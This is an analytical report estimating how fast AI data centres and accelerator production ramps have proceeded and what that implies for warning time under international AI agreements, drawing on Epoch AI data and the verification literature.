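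Amazon built Project Rainier at New Carlisle, Indiana. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and estimates that the seven buildings were operating by June 23, 2025, 16 months later. Epoch AI inferred the June date from the roofs, which had been complete for more than five months. The total of about 500,000 chips is more certain, because the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed it in mid-October. Amazon then called the project "fully operational", with seven of its 30 planned buildings filled.

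Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, has no clear starting date. Meta has had data centres there since 2017, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the site as a patchwork of ordinary buildings, rented space and weatherproof tents. Meta calls the tents "rapid deployment structures", according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. Epoch AI has also changed its estimates a lot. In April 2026 it stopped counting six of the site's buildings. A later version of its data showed nothing running in September 2025 and the equivalent of 680,000 H100s by May 18, 2026. In October 2026, however, its estimate was 536,000.

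The next table compares how quickly accelerators were installed. The conversion to H100s uses Epoch AI's figures, in which one Blackwell accelerator equals about 2.5 H100s and one Trainium2 equals 0.6.

| Site | First site work to 100,000 running | Accelerators installed per month | The same in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 5 months | 29,000–41,000 | 29,000–41,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 8 months | 42,000 | 106,000 |
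| Abilene | 19 months | 16,000–20,000 | 40,000–51,000 |
| Project Rainier | 16 months at most | 48,000–75,000 | 29,000–45,000 |
| Prometheus | no clear start | 17,000–34,000 | 43,000–86,000 |

The monthly rates cover different kinds of periods. The Colossus rate runs from the first rack to late September 2024. The Colossus 2 rate covers the 330,000 accelerators added between October 2025 and June 2026. The Abilene rate starts in June 2025, and its lower figure is for the first two buildings and its higher figure for the first six. Amazon hasn't said when it installed the first chips for Rainier, so the Rainier rate starts with the project's announcement in December 2024 and ends in either June or October 2025. The range for Prometheus comes from Epoch AI's two estimates.

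xAI's advantage lies mainly in the buildings. Both of its sites used existing ones, and both had 100,000 accelerators running within eight months of the first site work. The sites on empty land needed more than a year. Once racks could go in, the gap was much smaller. Abilene filled its first building with 50,000 accelerators in about three months, while Colossus took two and a half to three and a half months for 100,000. A monthly rate of 16,000 to 75,000 means that 100,000 accelerators take between six weeks and six months to install.

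All five sites had enough power for their early stages, since the accelerators could not have run without it. Colossus and Colossus 2 relied on generators to get that power in time. At Abilene, an existing substation was large enough for the first two buildings.

### Installed accelerators that do little work

Even after a site passes its first tests, some of its accelerators may be idle. xAI had added 30,000 Blackwell accelerators to Colossus by July 2025. In September, images showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers and added large cooling towers. A third substation looked complete but didn't appear to be connected to the building. Although the accelerators were still installed, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's usable computing power by about a quarter and didn't restore it until November.

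Software and planning can waste much more. The Information reported in 2026 on xAI's model FLOPs utilization, the share of its accelerators' theoretical arithmetic that goes into its models. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of that reporting, gives about 11% across roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, compared with about 40% at other AI developers. If those figures are right:

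500,000 × 11% ÷ 40% ≈ 140,000

xAI was getting as much work from half a million accelerators as a typical competitor would get from about 140,000. The summary attributes the low figure partly to delays in synchronising tens of thousands of accelerators and partly to gaps between training jobs, while researchers study results and decide what to try next. It adds that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to make their usage look better.

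Colossus had been running for well over a year by the time of the 11% figure, so the figure does not describe a cluster in its first weeks. It also covers all of xAI's accelerators and may not be a good guide to any one site. Still, it limits what one can infer from installation dates. Nvidia reported in October 2024 that the Colossus network moved data at 95% of its full speed, but a network can do that while many of the accelerators connected to it are idle.

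An experienced user can take over a working cluster quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus's computing capacity and said it would have access within the month. The racks were already in place and xAI had long been running them, so most of the work in the fourth interval was done.

### From Microsoft's first GB200 rack to OpenAI's first models

Lockwood points out that Microsoft, which supplies computing power to OpenAI, first had a GB200 rack running in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, trained partly on such racks, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, trained entirely on them, in February 2026. The releases came 14 and 16 months after Microsoft's first rack was running. Lockwood concludes that a new accelerator takes about a year to start earning money.

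Hardware accounts for about half of the gap. One rack holds 72 accelerators, and a leading model needs tens of thousands. Nvidia's suppliers didn't solve the main faults in the GB200 racks until about May 2025, seven months after Microsoft had its first rack. OpenAI's site at Abilene received its first racks in June and filled its first building in late September.

Colossus gives a rough idea of how long model development takes on hardware that already works. xAI started training on part of the cluster in July 2024 and had all 100,000 H100s running in late September. It released Grok 3, which it had trained there, in February 2025, about five months after the full cluster was running. Faster installation would not shorten the main training, the later training that makes the model useful, or the tests that follow.

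On these figures, about seven of the 14 to 16 months come from immature or scarce racks and about five from model development. The other two to four months could be due to either, since OpenAI may have been tuning its software for the new racks or finishing other models on older accelerators first. The split is approximate because xAI and OpenAI build different models and neither has published a full training schedule.

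Lockwood's estimate of a year is also too long as a general estimate of when accelerators start earning money. Cloud companies were renting out Blackwell servers in 2025, months before OpenAI released a model trained on GB200 racks. A developer can also use new accelerators to run existing models for its customers as soon as the software works. The release of a new model is therefore a late sign of a new cluster, coming several months after the accelerators come into use.

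## The timelines compared, and how far they apply to a converted chip factory

Enough dates are public to estimate the full lag from tape-out to 100,000 units running for four accelerators: Nvidia's H100, Blackwell and Rubin, and AMD's MI300X. The estimates range from 14 to 27 months. TSMC made the dies for all four, so these lags are good evidence about companies that buy from TSMC but weaker evidence about a state that converts its own factory.

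### The cases side by side

The table gives every lag in months. An A means that the start and end dates both come from company statements or accounts. A B means at least one date comes from press reports or outside estimates. A C means at least one date depends on a rumour, a company's plan or an assumed manufacturing time.

| Accelerator | Tape-out to first silicon | First silicon to samples | Samples to volume shipment | Shipment to running cluster | Tape-out to 100,000 running | Main cause of delay |
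|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | – | – | 2.5–3.5 at Colossus (B) | 22–27 (C) | too little packaging capacity |
| Blackwell | – | 1–4 or more (C) | 4–9 (A) | 2–3 (B) | 14–20 or more (C) | mask change, new package, new rack |
| Rubin | 2–6 (C) | 4 or more (A) | 5–8 (A) | about 1 (B) | 15–18 (C) | none known |
| MI300X | – | 6–9 or more (C) | 0–6 (C) | – | 20–26 (C) | immature software |
| Google's first TPU | – | no customers | no customers | under 1, from first silicon (A) | – | none known |
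| Meta's second MTIA | – | no customers | no customers | under 9, from first silicon (A) | – | none known |
| Maia 200 | – | no customers | no customers | no number published | – | design changes and staff shortages |
| Trainium2 | – | – | – | 3–6, from first rental to 100,000 (B) | – | none known |
| Jalapeño | 6 (B) | no customers | none yet | none yet | over 13 so far (B) | second version, scarce memory, unfinished sites |
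| Ascend 910B | – | – | 5–10 (B) | 4, assumed (C) | – | none clear |
| Ascend 910C | – | – | 9–15 (B) | 4, assumed (C) | – | low yield, then scarce memory |
| Ascend 950PR | – | – | – | 4, assumed (C) | – | none clear |

For Huawei's chips, "volume shipment" again means the 100,000th unit. The total for the MI300X allows three months for installation.

The first column is nearly empty because most of the tape-out dates can't be used to fill it. The estimates for the H100 and Blackwell were made by subtracting the usual six months from the date of the first finished chips, so using them to measure that interval would be circular. Only Jalapeño has separately reported dates for tape-out and first finished chips, and both come from SemiAnalysis.

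The next table leaves out the four months assumed for Huawei and the in-house chips whose timelines start from a different point. It uses the median of the remaining cases' midpoints.

| Interval | Cases | Full range, months | Median, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out to first silicon | 2 | 2–6 | 5 |
| First silicon to samples | 3 | 1–9 | 4 |
| Samples to volume shipment | 5 | 0–15 | 6.5 |
| Shipment to running cluster | 3 | 1–3.5 | 2.5 |
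| Tape-out to 100,000 running | 4 | 14–27 | 20 |

Each row has only two to five cases, so one more product could move any of these medians by months. The second row is also a minimum, because the public knows only that first silicon existed by a certain date, not when it arrived. The last row leaves out Jalapeño, which will probably take at least two years from tape-out to reach 100,000 units. Including it would raise the median from 20 months to 23.

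### What goes with a long lag

The interval from samples to volume shipment varies most, partly because Huawei's is measured differently. Without Huawei, it still ranges from almost nothing to nine months.

SMIC took 3.5 to 5 years to get from its first known 7-nanometre chip to accelerators in large numbers. This is the longest delay, but it isn't in the table because it belongs to a manufacturing process rather than a product. The delay seems to depend on whether the process is new to the factory. Rubin's 3-nanometre process was new to Nvidia's data centre products, but TSMC had been making other chips at 3 nanometres for almost three years, and Rubin had no visible trouble with it.

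Blackwell had a new package, a new rack and a respin at the same time, so its timeline can't show how much delay each would have caused alone. Rubin reused the same type of package and almost all of the rack, and had no comparable delay.

The H100 had none of these problems, as far as anyone outside Nvidia knows, but it still took the longest overall. Weak demand and then scarce packaging held it back after the first shipments. A shortage of one part can therefore delay a product that has no technical problems.

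### Lead times in the verification literature

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have published several lead times, but most don't measure how quickly a factory can make enough chips to fill a data centre.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask which verification tools governments would have to start building early. They estimate that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to make up most of the installed stock. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. Chips that can run AI models but not practically train them would take at least two years to develop and test before mass production. These estimates are their own judgements, and they don't cite any accelerator's actual ramp to support them.

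The cases above suggest that two years is optimistic for a new design. OpenAI needed about 16 months from its first hiring to Jalapeño's tape-out, and the median accelerator then took 20 months to reach 100,000 units, which adds up to about three years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 100,000 units would be about 0.5% of the stock. Nvidia's three million Blackwells from the first four quarters of production would be 15%, though a larger share of the computing power. Two years might be enough if the security features could be added to a nearly finished design.

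A state breaking an agreement has an easier job, because it needs no tamper-proofing and doesn't have to replace anyone's stock. The two-to-five-year figure therefore can't be used to estimate warning time.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argue that no one can make frontier AI chips covertly today because the factories required are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for some years but to weaken if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. As evidence, they cite the small number of suppliers. TSMC does almost all the advanced packaging, three companies make HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines. They give no lead time and use no data on production ramps.

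Their argument seems right for a new, hidden factory, but it doesn't apply to one that already exists at a known address and could switch from phone chips to accelerators. SMIC also shows that a manufacturer can make accelerators without one of those suppliers, although less powerful ones. It makes Ascend dies without EUV, and each Ascend 950 does only about half the arithmetic of an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production altogether at factories that monitors can't track. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, likewise describes new production as much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them.

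Converting a factory saves the time it takes to build one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at three to five years. That figure doesn't include the time a finished factory needs to start making a new product.

Two proposed notice periods come closer to warning time. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing. The figure is based on the fastest frontier data centre so far, which took about four months to build. But in Finke's scenario a rival outside the agreement already has the chips and is starting to build the data centre, so the four months cover only the last of the four intervals. Finke also notes that the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months.

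*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, asks for 12 months' notice of withdrawal. This would give inspectors time to certify that the departing state won't be able to develop dangerous AI. Neither proposal bases the length of the notice on chip production.

### Why a state might be faster than a company

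Commercial makers care about profit, reputation and warranty claims. A government in a hurry might ignore all three, so commercial timelines could overstate how long it would need to get from first silicon to volume deployment.

**Low yields** are only a small barrier to making 100,000 accelerators. A low die yield raises the number of wafers needed for each accelerator but doesn't delay the first one, and a state that controls a factory can start more wafers. Huawei has already accepted yields of 20 to 40%. At a 20% yield, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs need 12,500 wafers, which is about two-thirds of one month's output on the lowest published estimate of China's advanced capacity and less than a third on the highest.

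**Weaker testing.** A state would have no outside customers to satisfy, so it could use its chips while testing continued, as Google and Meta did, and skip most of the five months that Rubin spent between samples and shipments. Jalapeño is a counterexample, because OpenAI has no outside customers for it either and still hasn't announced a deployment.

Poorly tested chips also cause delays after installation. If they failed twice as often as Meta's H100s, a training run on 100,000 of them would stop every 15 minutes, and software that restarts the run quickly would matter more than the installation date.

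Spending more helps less than one might expect, because the companies compared here already spend heavily to avoid waiting. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026. A state also cannot buy priority for a whole production run.

**Reusing a proven design** would save the most time, since it removes the trial wafers, the bring-up and the risk of a respin. The GB300 accelerators went into the existing GB200 rack, and factories switched over within weeks. But the design has to be proven at the factory that will make it. Tesla taped out its AI5 chip separately for TSMC and Samsung, because a layout drawn for one company's process can't be used on another's. A state that held the files for a TSMC accelerator but controlled another company's factory would have to redo the layout, make new masks and debug the result.

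A departing state might also have places to put the chips. The US security policy think tank CNAS (2026) found that power for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production was replacing it in 2026. If an agreement had shut down large clusters, their buildings could be empty with power and cooling still connected, which would shorten the last interval.

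### Why a state might be slower

The companies in the record had help that a state might lose on the day it left an agreement.

The factory's own experience helped most. Nvidia put the H100 on a process that TSMC had already refined with other customers' chips. SMIC is the only factory that has learned to make accelerators without such experience, and it took years. Neither SMIC nor Huawei was going as fast as it could, so a determined state would probably beat SMIC's time, though it seems unlikely to match TSMC's.

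Foreign suppliers matter too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The paper adds that a factory needs service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment as well as complete production lines.

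SMIC reached its newest process under US export controls, but that doesn't disprove the point, because SMIC was only partly isolated. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories keep restricted machines running. A factory that lost all foreign service would presumably do worse, though perhaps not at once, because it could run for a while on stored parts and chemicals. The loss would hurt a three-year effort much more than a seven-month one.

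The strongest evidence for this argument is that a shortage of memory held Huawei back even when it had plenty of dies. A state with neither its own HBM industry nor a stockpile of HBM would face the same limit, however many wafers it could process.

There is less evidence on hiring. Staff shortages reportedly slowed Maia 200, and OpenAI had to build a team from scratch, but both delays came before tape-out. A converted factory already has its process engineers. It might lack chip designers and packaging specialists, though a state reusing a proven design would need few designers.

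### Two estimates, from first wafers to 100,000 running

The low estimate is for a state with an experienced factory that uses EUV, an accelerator design already proven there, a working packaging plant, a stock of HBM and empty data centres. The high estimate is for a state whose factory has an advanced process without EUV but has never made an accelerator, whose accelerator design needs one respin, and whose memory supply is small. Both estimates start when the first wafers enter the factory, so they leave out chip design and the first set of masks.

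| Step | Low estimate | Months | High estimate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial chips | none, proven design | 0 | 110 layers at 1.5 days each, then 6 weeks of packaging and test | 6.8 |
| Finding faults | none | 0 | as long as Rubin's known wait from lab to samples | 4 |
| Corrected chips | none | 0 | 10 days for masks, then the first step again | 7.1 |
| Checking the correction | none | 0 | assumed | 2 |
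| First production wafers | 80 layers at 1 day each | 2.6 | 110 layers at 1.5 days each | 5.4 |
| Packaging and test | assumed | 1 | 6 weeks | 1.4 |
| Making 100,000 | 50,000 a month | 2 | 10,000 a month | 10 |
| Installing the last batch | pace of the first Rubin racks | 1 | pace assumed for Huawei | 4 |
| Total | | 6.6 | | 40.7 |

The monthly outputs come from the output model used earlier for the H100. In the low estimate, packaging sets the limit at 50,000 good accelerators a month. With 60 dies on a wafer, a 50% die yield, one die per accelerator and 95% of packages working:

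wafers per month = 50,000 ÷ (60 × 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 1,750

At five stacks each, all 100,000 accelerators would use about 530,000 stacks of HBM, or 4% of what Chinese firms acquired before the US controls took effect. Technicians would have to install 50,000 accelerators a month to keep up, which is faster than xAI managed at Colossus but within the estimated range for Amazon's Project Rainier.

In the high estimate, memory sets the limit. The state gets 100,000 stacks a month, about 60% of what Patel and colleagues expected from China's CXMT in 2026. Each accelerator needs eight stacks, and 80% of packages work:

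accelerators per month = 100,000 ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 10,000

With two dies per accelerator, 80 dies on a wafer and a 20% yield, the factory has to start about 1,560 wafers a month. Both estimates amount to only a small part of a large factory's capacity. Converting more of the factory would not help either state unless that state also found more packaging or memory.

Actual times could fall outside these two totals. In 2023 Nvidia planned to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. A state that could package accelerators at that rate would finish 100,000 in three weeks instead of two months. If it could also install them that quickly, the low estimate would fall to about 5.4 months. A factory that had to develop its process first could take longer than 41 months, as SMIC did.

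The high estimate also assumes that the state waits for tested chips before starting production, which Nvidia didn't do with Rubin. If the state treated the corrected chips as its first production batch, it would save almost nine months and reach 100,000 in about 32 months, but it would risk having to scrap the whole batch if the correction failed.

The assumption about the design affects the estimate more than any other. Without the first four rows, the high estimate drops from 41 months to 21. Monitors of an agreement would therefore learn a lot from knowing whether a factory has ever produced a working accelerator and, if so, which one.

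### From build time to warning time

Monitors get the full 6.6 or 41 months only if they notice the first wafers on the day they go in. In general:

warning time = build time − time to notice − time to agree on a response

Suppose inspectors visit a factory once a quarter and governments need two months to agree on what the inspectors found and how to respond. Up to five months could then pass before governments decide. That would leave less than two months before 100,000 accelerators are running under the low estimate, and three years under the high one. Monthly inspections would add two months to both, more than doubling the time left under the low estimate but barely changing it under the high one.

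How much warning is enough depends on how other states would use it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Its response window is the time a country that breaks the pause needs to catch up, minus the delay before the other can respond. With the illustrative payoffs Gan chose, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the window falls below 6.89 months. This threshold depends on those assumed payoffs and isn't a measurement.

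A state also needs time to train a new AI model on the chips. xAI released Grok 3 about five months after all of Colossus was running. Adding five months to the low estimate gives 11.6 months from first wafers to a finished model, which would leave 4.7 months to notice and respond before the window fell below Gan's threshold. Quarterly inspections followed by two months of deliberation could take a week or two longer than that. The comparison is loose because a state can start training before it installs its last accelerator, and its first model may not catch up.

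It also assumes that the departing state starts with no accelerators. A state that kept a large stock from before the agreement could use it immediately, and factory monitoring would give no warning. Factory monitoring is useful only alongside a reliable count of existing chips, which is the harder task according to *The Closing Window*.

The warning time shrinks further if the threshold is lower, such as the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind. For a threshold of 10,000 accelerators, the low estimate falls only from 6.6 months to 4.8, because most of that time passes before the first accelerator is finished. The high estimate falls from 41 months to 32.
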